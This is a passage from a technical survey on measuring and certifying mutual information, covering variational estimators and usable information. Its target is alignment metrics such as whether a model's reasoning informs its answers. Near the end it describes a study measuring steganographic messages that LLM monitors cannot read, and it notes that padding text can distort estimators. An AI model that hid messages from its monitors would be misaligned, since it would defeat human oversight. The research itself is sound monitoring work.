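Another option is to measure dependence on a different scale. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extends McAllester and Stratos's argument to a family of dependence measures, including one based on total variation. This measure is half the summed absolute difference between the real joint table and the table expected under independence. It never exceeds 1, and samples can certify values up to very nearly 1. The critic above would certify about 0.75, which is its acceptance rate for true pairs minus its acceptance rate for mismatched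 ones, less an allowance for sampling error. But total variation is close to 1 for any strong dependence, so it hardly distinguishes 20 nats from 40.

Robertson and Koyejo used this approach to tell faithful texts from distorted or careless ones without a correct answer for comparison. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, whether two texts came from the same source. Across ten kinds of task, including translation and summarisation, a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one problematic text 73% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The same model was 66% accurate when it judged quality with the source at hand. Accuracy with the same-source question fell to 54% in peer review, the hardest task.

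Access to log-probabilities also helps, because an evaluator who has it could apply a method from *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) to prompts. The method certifies how much information an output has about which of K inputs produced it. It uses the log-ratio of an output's probability under its own input to its average probability under all K inputs. The mean of this log-ratio is the mutual information. A single value is never above ln K, and it falls below −c with probability at most e^(−c), so raising all such low values to −c adds at most e^(−c) to the mean. The values are then bounded, so standard confidence intervals for their mean are valid. With 1,000 prompts, 10,000 outputs and log-ratios with a variance of 1, the certified value is about 0.06 nats below the estimate. This takes ten million probability evaluations, because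 the evaluator needs each output's probability under every prompt.

Assumptions about the distribution can replace access. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (Li, 2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for numerical vectors, assuming that the density of Y given X changes smoothly and stays between two positive constants, c and B. These constants limit the mutual information to ln(B/c), which is 4.6 nats if the density stays between 0.1 and 10, so the assumptions exclude distributions with very large mutual information. They suit physical measurements better than text, since it is unclear what smoothness would mean for strings of words.

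Entropy is much easier to bound from above than from below, because any predictor's cross-entropy is an upper bound on it. McAllester and Stratos show that if a predictor's loss on a single text never exceeds F, its average loss over N new texts is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy with probability 1 − δ. For 100-character passages, a predictor that always leaves some probability for random characters has a maximum loss of about 330 nats. With 10,000 passages and 99% confidence, the margin is 5.4 nats, so an evaluator could certify that the entropy is below, say, 105 nats. A lower bound from the same passages could not exceed about 23 nats.

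### The difference-of-entropies estimator

Since cross-entropy is easy to measure, McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropies. One predictor learns to predict X alone, and another learns to predict X from Y. The estimate is the first predictor's average loss minus the second's:

Î(X;Y) = Ĥ(X) − Ĥ(X|Y)

Both losses tend to be too high, because no predictor is perfect. Subtracting one from the other leaves an error of unknown sign. Li proves that when the evaluator measures the losses on new data, the average error is exactly

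KL error of the predictor without Y − KL error of the predictor with Y

The estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value, as the mouse example from the first section shows. The true value there is 0.193 nats. If the predictor that sees the cheese is overconfident and assigns a 90% probability to the mouse going towards it, the estimate falls to 0.148. If instead the predictor that cannot see the cheese wrongly assigns a 70% probability to the mouse going left, the estimate rises to 0.280. With both errors, it is 0.236. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the bias in estimators of this type to separately fitted models that are inconsistent with each other.

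In exchange, the estimator's output has no upper limit. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, though the researchers had tuned its settings against the known answer. On real text, using small language models of the time, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for pairs of translated English and German sentences. As a check, the researchers shuffled the pairs, which should bring the mutual information to zero. The estimates were then −2.4 and −2.6 bits, which must be errors because mutual information cannot be negative.

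The results on shuffled pairs make it unlikely that the estimator reports large amounts of information where there is none, but they are only weak evidence of its accuracy on the real pairs, where the second predictor's task is much harder. The researchers had 68,348 article pairs for training, and even with that many samples, no method could certify more than 39 bits. The estimate of 120 bits may well be about right, but it cannot be proved from this data.

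Robertson and Koyejo's experiments give a reason for caution when someone might manipulate the text. They computed the difference of entropies with log-probabilities from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, then added a fixed run of the letter X to the end of every text. This padding leaves the true mutual information unchanged because anyone can remove it, but the average estimate rose, and the share of faithful pairs that scored above problematic ones fell from 69% to 61%.

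### Detecting dependence

An evaluator who only wants to know whether two variables are related at all is in a better position. A permutation test answers this question with a guarantee for any distribution and any sample size:

1. Compute some measure of dependence on the real pairs, such as the plug-in mutual information.
2. Shuffle the Y values among the pairs and compute the measure again. Repeat this 999 times.
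3. Report a dependence if the real value is among the ten highest of the 1,000.

If X and Y are independent, the real pairing is one more random pairing, so the chance that it lands in the top ten is at most 1%. This holds even if the measure is badly biased, because the bias affects the shuffled values in the same way.

A valid test can still miss a real dependence. For example, when no text repeats, shuffling leaves the plug-in estimate unchanged, so a test based on that estimate would never detect dependence. The evaluator needs a measure that responds to content, such as a critic's score. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that, with a suitable measure, a test can control its false-alarm rate at every sample size and eventually detect any dependence. The number of samples this takes depends on the distribution.

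### Detecting dependence given the prompt

Alignment metrics usually concern whether X and Y are related once the prompt Z is known. If X is the reasoning and Y the answer, shuffling answers among different prompts would not test this, because it also breaks the connection between each answer and its prompt. The test would report a dependence even if the reasoning and the answer were related only through the prompt.

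Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when Z is continuous, a valid test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has no power. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every distribution with a density in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real conditional dependence, for every dependent distribution and every sample size. An evaluator would do as well by ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

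The proof starts with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, and hides the value of X inside Z. Suppose one sample has X = 0.73 and Z = 0.41. Changing Z to 0.4100000073 stores X in its last digits. Anyone who knows the new Z can read off X, so X adds no information about Y, and the two are conditionally independent. But the data have barely changed, and if the hidden digits are far enough to the right, the test will report a dependence almost as often as before. Since it is allowed to do so at most 5% of the time on the altered data, it can do so at most about 5% of the time on the original. The full proof adds a little noise and chooses among many ways of hiding X, so that it works for any test.

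Sutherland proves that no test can detect every conditional dependence, even if its false-alarm rate only has to settle at the intended level as the sample grows, for each distribution separately. Some tests that meet this weaker requirement do detect all dependence above a chosen threshold, given enough data.

In real data, one variable is rarely hidden in the distant digits of another. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces the common failures to prediction errors instead. Many tests first predict X and Y from Z and then check whether what remains is related. If both predictions miss some of Z's influence, the remainders are related through Z, and the test raises a false alarm. Shah and Peters propose a test of this kind that checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. Its false-alarm rate is approximately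 right if the product of the predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N. An evaluator who applies this test with prompts as Z has to trust that the predictors capture nearly everything about how a prompt shapes the reasoning and the answer.

Prompts are text, which is discrete, so Shah and Peters's theorem does not strictly apply to them. When Z is discrete, an evaluator can test whether X and Y are independent within each value of Z. But if every prompt in a conversation log occurs only once, each group has one member and independence can't be tested within it. The test that Seyfried and colleagues propose for conditional mutual information also needs repeated values of Z, because it swaps the Y values of two samples with the same Z to simulate conditional independence. For 10,000 prompts, binary X and Y, and a threshold of 0.1 nats, their result gives a sample size on the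 order of 45,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

With a language model, the evaluator can repeat Z by running the same prompt many times. All the runs share exactly the same Z, so independence given the prompt becomes ordinary independence within those runs. The permutation test is valid again if the evaluator shuffles answers only among runs of the same prompt.

Comparing the estimate with shuffled values can detect very small amounts of information. With 50 prompts, 100 runs per prompt, and five categories each for the reasoning and the answers, the plug-in bias is still about 0.08 nats. But if the reasoning and answers are unrelated given the prompt, the average estimate over the 50 prompts has a standard deviation of only 0.004. A true value of 0.02 nats would raise that average to about 0.10, five standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled values. The evaluator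 could then be confident that some information is present, even though the raw estimate is five times the true value. The result applies only to these 50 prompts unless the evaluator chose them at random from the population of interest.

Sometimes the evaluator cannot repeat Y, for instance when it is a customer's reaction to a conversation that took place only once. Being able to repeat X is then enough. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) describes a test for cases where the distribution of X given Z is known. For each prompt, the evaluator draws a second reasoning text from the same model, and a critic uses the customer's reaction to guess which text is the original. If the reasoning has no connection with the reaction beyond the prompt, the critic will be right half the time on average, and the probability that it is right for at least 550 of 1,000 prompts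 is about 0.1%. The second text must come from exactly the same model, settings and conversation history as the first. If the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the critic may identify the original by its older style alone.

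## Lower bounds learned by neural networks

A permutation test can show that two variables, X and Y, are related, but it cannot measure how much information they share. For text and images, researchers often estimate this mutual information by training a neural network to raise a variational lower bound, a quantity whose expected value never exceeds the true mutual information. Better training brings the bound closer to that value. The network is usually a critic, which takes one value of X and one of Y and scores how well they match.

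These methods can work well when the true information is a few nats. Above that, some produce estimates that stop rising, others become erratic, and a few regularly overestimate the information.

### From a predictor to a critic

One of these bounds, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003, uses a predictor instead of a critic. The evaluator samples pairs and trains a model q(x|y) to predict X from Y. Mutual information is H(X) − H(X|Y), and the predictor's cross-entropy is never below H(X|Y), so

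I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[ln q(x|y)]

The bound is tight, meaning equal to the true information, when the predictor gives the true conditional probabilities. The overconfident predictor of the cheese's side did not, so its bound was 0.148 nats instead of 0.193.

The bound requires H(X), which an evaluator knows if they generated X themselves but not if X is natural text. McAllester and Stratos's difference of entropies puts a second predictor's loss in its place, and the guarantee is lost. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show how a critic avoids the problem. They build the predictor from the true distribution of X, reweighted by the critic's score f:

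q(x|y) = p(x) e^f(x,y) / Z(y)

Here Z(y) is the average of e^f(x,y) over values of x drawn without regard to y, and it makes the probabilities sum to 1. When this predictor goes into the Barber-Agakov bound, p(x) cancels against H(X):

I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[f(x,y)] − E[ln Z(y)]

E_true is the average over true pairs. The evaluator no longer needs to compute p(x), only to sample from it, but this version still needs an accurate Z(y) for every single y. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln Z(y) is at most the logarithm of the average Z(y). Substituting the larger quantity gives a bound named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

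I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[f(x,y)] − ln E_sep[e^f(x,y)]

E_sep is the average over pairs whose x and y the evaluator draws separately, usually by shuffling the true pairs. Researchers call these partners negatives. The bound is tight when f is the log-ratio ln[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], with or without an added constant. The ratio is how often two values occur together divided by how often they would if they were independent. In the mouse example, the ratio is 1.6 when the mouse goes towards the cheese and 0.4 when it goes away.

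MINE trains a neural network as the critic by maximising a sample estimate of this bound. The estimate subtracts the logarithm of a sample mean, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the true mean, so the estimate is too high on average. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's output is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information.

XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan's bound (NWJ) avoids the logarithm. For any positive z, ln z ≤ z/e, and applying this to Z(y) gives

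I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[f(x,y)] − (1/e) E_sep[e^f(x,y)]

The evaluator samples the same two kinds of pairs as for MINE. Both terms in NWJ are plain averages, so the estimate is unbiased for any critic fixed in advance. But the critic has to learn the right scale, because the bound is tight only when f equals 1 plus the log-ratio. If the evaluator uses the mouse's log-ratio without adding 1, NWJ gives 0.193 − 0.368 = −0.175 nats.

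The NWJ bound holds for every critic, however the evaluator trained it. Poole and colleagues found that maximising NWJ directly could be unstable because of the exponential, and that training a classifier to tell true pairs from separately drawn ones worked better. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's log-odds are the log-ratio, so the evaluator can add 1 to the trained classifier's log-odds and use the result as the NWJ critic.

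### InfoNCE and the log K cap

InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the problem into multiple choice. The evaluator samples K true pairs. For each y, the critic scores all K values of x, and the formula compares the true partner's score with the average:

I_NCE = E[ ln ( e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / m ) ], where m = (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xⱼ,yᵢ)

The best critic is the log-ratio plus any function of y alone, since adding the same amount to all K scores changes nothing. The original argument that this is a lower bound relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first exact proof:

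1. Take one true pair and add K − 1 unrelated values of x. They carry no information about y, so all K candidates together share exactly as much information with y as the true partner does.
2. In the NWJ bound, use 1 + ln(e^f/m) as the critic, where e^f belongs to the true partner. The first term becomes 1 + I_NCE.
3. The second term is the average of e^f/m when y is unrelated to all the candidates. The candidates are then interchangeable, and their K ratios always add up to K, so each averages 1. The second term is therefore 1, which leaves I_NCE.

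The cap exists because the average m includes the true partner's exponentiated score, e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ). The other exponentiated scores are positive, so m is at least e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ)/K, and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most K. Each term is therefore at most ln K, whatever the data or the critic.

With K = 64, the cap is 4.16 nats. If the true information is 10 nats, the estimate is at least 5.84 nats too low. Song and Ermon tested this case on artificial data and measured a bias of 5.89 nats with a variance of 0.00 to two decimals, so repeating the estimate would not reveal the error. The cap reaches 10 nats only at K = 22,026. A critic that takes x and y together as input would then have to score 485 million combinations. A critic that encodes each x and each y once and multiplies the codes needs about 44,000 network passes. Poole and colleagues found that this second design made the NWJ estimates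 worse but affected InfoNCE less.

InfoNCE can fall short of the mutual information even when its cap is above the true value. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the highest value InfoNCE can reach is a K-way Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence equals the information that y and the K candidates give about which position the true partner occupies. A position among K has an entropy of at most ln K, which also explains the cap. For any finite K, the divergence is below the mutual information unless both are zero. In the mouse example with K = 2, a perfect critic gives 0.096 nats, half the true value, although the cap is 0.69. With K = 64, the shortfall is about 0.003 nats.

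Ryu and colleagues also propose InfoNCE-anchor, a modification in which some of the critic's training examples contain no true partner and "none of these" is a possible answer. In ordinary InfoNCE, doubling e^f for every candidate has no effect, so the critic never learns the scale of the ratios. With the extra answer, the same doubling makes "none of these" less likely, so training fixes the scale. The evaluator then averages the learned log-ratio over true pairs.

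InfoNCE-anchor was the most accurate of the estimators compared in tests on artificial variables, images of digits and encoded film reviews, where the true values ranged from 2 to 10 bits. Its estimate isn't capped at log K, but it isn't a lower bound either. A critic that overstates every ratio by 10% raises the estimate by 0.095 nats.

### Rare events and exponential variance

MINE and NWJ have no such cap, but both depend on the average of e^f over separately drawn pairs. With an ideal critic this amounts to averaging the ratio r = p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), whose true mean is 1. Song and Ermon prove that with n separately drawn pairs,

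Variance of the average of r ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

The variance of r over these pairs is E_sep[r²] − 1. Weighting separately drawn pairs by r gives the distribution of true pairs, so the variance equals E_true[r] − 1. By Jensen's inequality, E_true[r] is at least e raised to the average of ln r over true pairs, which is e^I.

The variance of the NWJ estimate is at least this large at every sample size, and the variance of the MINE estimate approaches this bound in large samples. With 10 nats of true information and n = 64, the variance is at least 344, so the standard deviation is at least 18.5 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat would take at least 22,025 separately drawn pairs, or about 485 million if the true information were 20 nats.

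The cause is a rare event with a huge effect. Suppose X has 22,026 equally likely values and Y always equals X, so the true information is 10 nats. The ratio r is 22,026 when x and y match and zero otherwise. If we draw x and y separately for 64 pairs, there is a 99.7% chance that none match. The average of r is then 0 instead of 1, and NWJ gives 11 nats. About once in 345 runs, a single match raises the average to 344, and NWJ gives −333. These results average to 10, but an evaluator who ran it a few times would almost certainly see 11 every time.

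MINE can do worse on the same data. For a critic that scores 10 for a match and −5 for anything else, the Donsker-Varadhan bound is 9.99 nats, almost exactly right. But when none of the 64 pairs match, the second term is −5, and subtracting it from 10 gives an estimate of 15 nats.

McAllester and Stratos trace the error in MINE's sample-size theorem to the same exponential. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a number of samples that grows with the square of the averaged quantity's range. MINE averages e^f, but the proof uses the range of f. If the scores f run from 0 to 10, the square of the range is 100 for f and about 485 million for e^f.

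Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping. In the second term of MINE's formula, they replace any e^f above e^τ with e^τ and any below e^(−τ) with e^(−τ), where τ is a setting the evaluator chooses. A quantity confined to an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the interval's width squared, so the variance of the clipped average is at most

(e^τ − e^(−τ))²/(4n)

The published theorem omits the square. With τ = 1 and n = 64, the limit is 0.02, however large the true information.

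But clipping adds a bias that more samples cannot remove. For the 22,026 values and the critic above, the estimate would be 11.0 nats with τ = 1 and 14.3 nats with τ = 5, even with unlimited data. Song and Ermon call the method the Smoothed Mutual Information "Lower-bound" Estimator (SMILE), and put "Lower-bound" in quotation marks themselves.

The estimators were compared on two artificial tasks, each with a true mutual information of 10 nats and batches of 64 samples. The first task used pairs (x, y) of correlated 20-dimensional Gaussian variables. The second cubed every y, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged.

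| Estimator | Bias, Gaussian | Variance, Gaussian | Bias, cubed | Variance, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.89 | 0.00 | 5.99 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 2.97 | 99.0 | 4.70 | 3.23 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2.16 | 0.30 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.16 | 0.26 |
| SMILE without clipping | 0.22 | 1.54 | 2.81 | 0.94 |

The last row is MINE's formula with a critic trained as a classifier. Clipping cut its variance to between a fifth and a third of its unclipped value, but the estimates could be biased in either direction. With τ = 1, cubing one variable raised the bias from 0.03 to 2.16 nats, so the low bias on Gaussian data is weak evidence about other data. The NWJ variances are below the theoretical minimum of 344 because the trained critics were not ideal. The paper also lists a mean squared error of 28 for NWJ on the Gaussian task, which is impossible with a variance of 99, so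 the exact figures there are doubtful.

Poole and colleagues offer a compromise between InfoNCE and NWJ that is still a valid lower bound. Its denominator mixes InfoNCE's average m, with weight α, and a learned function of y, with weight 1 − α. Setting α = 1 gives InfoNCE, and α = 0 gives NWJ. The cap becomes ln(K/α), which is 8.76 nats for K = 64 and α = 0.01. Lowering α raises the cap but also the variance. On their harder, nonlinear test problem, α = 0.01 gave the best estimates, but none of their bounds had both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch small. Foresti and colleagues found in 2026 that MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE still could not estimate large values.

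### When a "lower bound" exceeds the truth

Three things can go wrong with these estimators, and they push the result in different directions.

| Source of error | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic is not optimal | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Too few negatives | Too high on average | Right on average, with large scatter | Too low |
| Training and evaluation share data | Too high | Too high | Too high, up to ln K |

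An evaluator who only wants a lower bound can use a poor critic, because the inequalities hold for every critic. With too few negatives, MINE can overestimate the true mutual information even if its critic is nearly perfect, as happened with the estimate of 15 nats. NWJ estimates can also exceed the true value in most samples, although their average does not.

Overfitting affects all three bounds. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, all different, and the critic is large enough to memorise them. It learns to score 10 for each of these pairs and 0 for every other pairing. On the same data, MINE gives 10 nats and InfoNCE with K = 64 gives 4.16, although the true mutual information is zero. A higher score for the memorised pairs would raise MINE's estimate. The plug-in estimator also overestimates mutual information when texts never repeat.

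On new pairs, the memorising critic would score everything 0, and both estimates would be zero. Evaluating on separate data therefore makes an overfitted critic give a loose lower bound instead of an inflated estimate. InfoNCE and NWJ can then exceed the true value only through chance variation in the evaluation sample. For InfoNCE this variation is usually small, and the evaluator can reduce it by averaging over more batches. The distribution-free ceiling on what an evaluator can certify from samples still applies.

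Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume unlimited data and so leave out overfitting. Foresti and colleagues varied the number of training samples. With 100 samples, InfoNCE's average error was 2.70 nats for their smallest network and 3.16 for their largest, which suggests overfitting. With 10,000 samples, the largest network did slightly better than the smallest, at 1.07 nats against 1.14. Increasing the number of samples beyond 2,000 barely helped.

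### Bracketing the truth with known probabilities

Estimation is often easier with a language model. Let X be a context, such as a chain of thought, and Y the output that follows it. An evaluator with access to the model's log-probabilities can compute p(y|x) exactly and has to estimate only p(y), the output's probability averaged over all the contexts the model might have produced.

Barber and Agakov also derived an upper bound for this situation. For any distribution q over outputs,

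I(X;Y) ≤ E[ln p(y|x) − ln q(y)]

The right-hand side exceeds the true information by KL(p(y)‖q(y)), so the bound is tight when q(y) equals p(y). A second language model that predicts the output without seeing the context could serve as q.

Poole and colleagues describe a pair of bounds that need no second model. The evaluator draws K contexts, samples one output from each, and computes the probability of every output under every context. For each output, the evaluator takes the log of its probability under its own context and subtracts the log of an average:

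- Averaging over all K contexts gives a lower bound. This is InfoNCE with ln p(y|x) as the critic, which is already an optimal critic.
- Averaging over the other K − 1 contexts gives an upper bound. It is the Barber-Agakov upper bound with q built from contexts that had no part in producing the output.

Both bounds hold in expectation. Nothing needs training, so a poor critic and overfitting are no longer possible, and the only remaining problem is having too few contexts.

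Suppose that, for one prompt, half of a model's possible chains of thought lead it to answer yes with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Overall, yes and no are equally likely, so the true mutual information between reasoning and answer is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The evaluator draws three chains of thought. The first two make yes more likely, the third makes no more likely, and each produces its more likely answer.

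| Answer | Probability under its own reasoning | Average over all three | Average over the other two | Lower-bound term | Upper-bound term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: yes | 0.9 | 0.633 | 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.588 |
| 2: yes | 0.9 | 0.633 | 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.588 |
| 3: no | 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.1 | 0.898 | 2.197 |
| Mean | | | | 0.534 | 1.124 |

In this draw, even the lower bound is above the true value of 0.368. Averaged over all possible draws of three, the bounds are 0.249 and 0.623, and the true value lies between them. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the procedure many times and allow for sampling error in both bounds. For a single answer, the lower-bound term can exceed the upper-bound term. If the second chain of thought had produced the unlikely answer "no", its lower-bound term would have been −1.30 and its upper-bound term −1.61.

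Repeating the procedure makes the two averages more precise but does not narrow the gap between them, which requires more contexts per draw. With 16 contexts, the bounds in this example average about 0.35 and 0.39. To estimate the information conditional on the prompt, the evaluator must take all the contexts in a draw from the same prompt.

The lower bound can support a claim that reasoning is informative about the answer, and the upper bound can support a claim that a text reveals little about a secret.

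The lower and upper bounds are too far apart to be useful when the true information is well above ln K. Suppose each long output is e^100 times less likely under any other context than under its own. With K = 64, the lower bound is 4.16 nats and the upper bound is 100, and the true value could be almost anywhere between them. Poole and colleagues found that the upper bound had large bias and variance when K was too small. *CLUB* (2020) reports that a version of the upper bound that must also learn p(y|x) is numerically unstable in real applications. Anwar and colleagues apply the lower bound to chains of thought with K = 16, which limits their estimates to 2.77 nats on average.

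## Metrics defined by a chosen class of predictors

The neural estimators in the previous section try to estimate the true mutual information, which doesn't depend on how much computation anyone can do. An evaluator can instead choose a class of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain design, and define the metric by how well the best predictor in that class performs. Any information these predictors cannot detect then counts as absent. This makes estimation much easier, but the result depends on the choice of predictors as well as on the system.

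### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information, or V-information, for a class V of predictors. Each predictor f receives either a value of X or a blank input, written ∅, and returns a probability distribution over Y. The definition compares the lowest cross-entropies that the class can reach with and without X:

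H_V(Y|X) = lowest value of E[−ln f[x](y)] over all f in V

H_V(Y) = lowest value of E[−ln f[∅](y)] over all f in V

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The class must allow "optional ignorance", meaning that for any distribution one of its predictors can return, the class also includes a predictor that returns that distribution for every input. Seeing X then cannot make the best prediction worse on average, so usable information is never negative. It is zero when X and Y are independent. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value for a single case can still be negative, if the model would have predicted that case better without the input.

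If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is the share of variance explained (R²) multiplied by the variance of Y.

Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But its usable information for ordinary language-processing models is close to zero, and decrypting it increases its usable information. Mutual information cannot increase in this way, because of the data processing inequality.

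The coin-flip example from the first section is a one-bit version. Let m be the message, k a random key bit, and c the encrypted bit, which records whether m and k differ. Together, c and k have ln 2 = 0.693 nats of mutual information with m. But the usable information is zero for a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, because neither c nor k is related to m by itself. Adding a third input that records whether c and k differ raises the usable information to 0.693 nats.

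Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted. Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so X can be highly informative about Y for a realistic predictor while Y is nearly useless for predicting X.

*Data Checklist* (2024) describes usable information as less than mutual information when the model class is limited. This is true if the class can represent the overall distribution of Y, because then only H_V(Y|X) can be too high. Representing that distribution is easy when Y has only a few categories. If the class can't represent it, usable information may exceed mutual information. For example, suppose the predictors of the mouse's movement must always give one direction a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their best cross-entropy is 1.204 nats without the cheese's location and 0.545 nats with it, so the usable information is 0.659 nats, more than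 three times the mutual information of 0.193 nats.

### The finite-sample guarantee

Xu and colleagues estimate usable information by finding the lowest average losses on N samples. If every log-probability that the class can return lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|estimate − I_V(X→Y)| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how closely the predictors' log-probabilities can follow plus and minus signs assigned to the samples at random. A class that can follow any assignment of signs can also fit chance patterns in the data. For many simple classes, R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

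Suppose Y is a yes-or-no property and every predictor gives each answer a probability of at least 1%, so B is 4.6. At 99% confidence, the second term is 0.30 nats with 10,000 samples and 0.03 nats with a million. The first term depends on the class of predictors. For a network large enough to memorise all the samples, R_N is about 2.3 and the first term is about 9 nats. The bound is then useless, because the quantity being estimated cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

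For linear predictors with Gaussian noise, Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error in terms of the maximum lengths of the vectors X and Y, regardless of their number of dimensions. With lengths of at most 1, the error is below 0.41 nats for 10,000 samples and below 0.041 nats for a million. These are worst-case figures, so the actual error may be much smaller.

The guarantee does not conflict with McAllester and Stratos's limit on what samples can certify. The source in their argument has a list of N² pairs, so its mutual information is at most 2 ln N. A language model too small to memorise the list would predict the texts as it would ordinary language, and its usable information could be 50 nats. An evaluator could certify those 50 nats for that class of models without certifying a similar amount of mutual information.

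For some purposes, the ranking of the estimates matters more than their values. Xu and colleagues tried to recover the tree of direct dependencies among 7 to 20 artificial variables, each with ten dimensions. Usable information gave more accurate trees than InfoNCE, NWJ or MINE at every sample size, even though the predictor classes did not match the distributions that produced the data. In one simulation, it needed only about 100 samples to recover the tree.

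Another test used videos of digits that moved in a completely predictable way. Every pair of frames in these videos has the same mutual information, but the information an image-predicting network could use fell as the frames got further apart. This decline was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

### What training and testing can get wrong

The guarantee assumes that the evaluator finds the best predictor in the class, but nobody can be sure of that with neural networks. *DispaRisk* (2024) uses a typical procedure, which trains a model on one part of the data, checks for overfitting on a validation set, and measures the loss on a held-out set.

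*An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) describes two opposite errors. The loss on the training data is too low because the model has fitted some of the noise, and the loss on new data is too high because the fitted model is not quite the best one. For a standard statistical model with p fitted parameters and n training samples, each error is about p/(2n) nats. A logistic regression with 100 irrelevant inputs and 1,000 samples would show about 0.05 nats of usable information on its training data and about −0.05 on new data, even though the true value is zero.

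If Y has only a few categories, the predictor without X only needs their frequencies, so nearly all the difficulty is in training the predictor that sees X. Training that predictor poorly makes the held-out estimate too low. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the class can use X, but a low one may only mean that training went badly. If Y is a long text, both predictors are hard to train, and the estimate can be too high or too low, as it can for the difference of entropies.

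A low value can also come from the wrong choice of class. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the result depends on a predictor's built-in assumptions as well as its power. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on three data sets from fairness research. They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of neural network, but other types could often still extract it. An evaluator who finds that one monitor can extract little from a text therefore cannot conclude that the same holds for a different monitor.

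### The gap between two observers

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence on the observer to measure hidden communication. The measure compares how much a message helps its intended reader with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that has no private understanding with the sender. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. The score can be accuracy instead of cross-entropy, which avoids comparing log-probabilities from different models.

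Suppose the message raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the trusted model's from 50% to 60%. The gap between the two gains is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. If each of the four accuracies comes from 1,000 separate attempts, the standard error of the gap is at most about 3 points, so sampling error is not the main difficulty. The evaluator also doesn't need innocent messages for comparison.

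Interpreting the gap is harder. The intended reader may benefit more from the message only because that model is better at using such texts, and a more capable trusted model might reduce the gap to zero. The result also applies only to the chosen task. A message that produces no gap when both models use it to answer a mathematics question could produce a large gap when they look for something else in it.

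### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues apply a similar idea to behaviour. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares uniform guessing with the best predictor in a class. All the predictors in the class are based on the assumption that the system is pursuing a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

The class includes every level of competence. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest entropy among those that achieve it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

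π_β(d|s) = e^(βU(d,s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′,s))

Here U(d,s) is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the best possible policy. The score for a system with policy π is

MEG = highest value over β of E_π[Σ (ln π_β(d|s) + ln A)]

where A is the number of available actions and the sum runs over the system's decisions.

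The mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 provides a one-step example. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Each β then predicts a certain probability of going towards the cheese:

| β | Predicted probability of going towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.101 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.193 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.148 |
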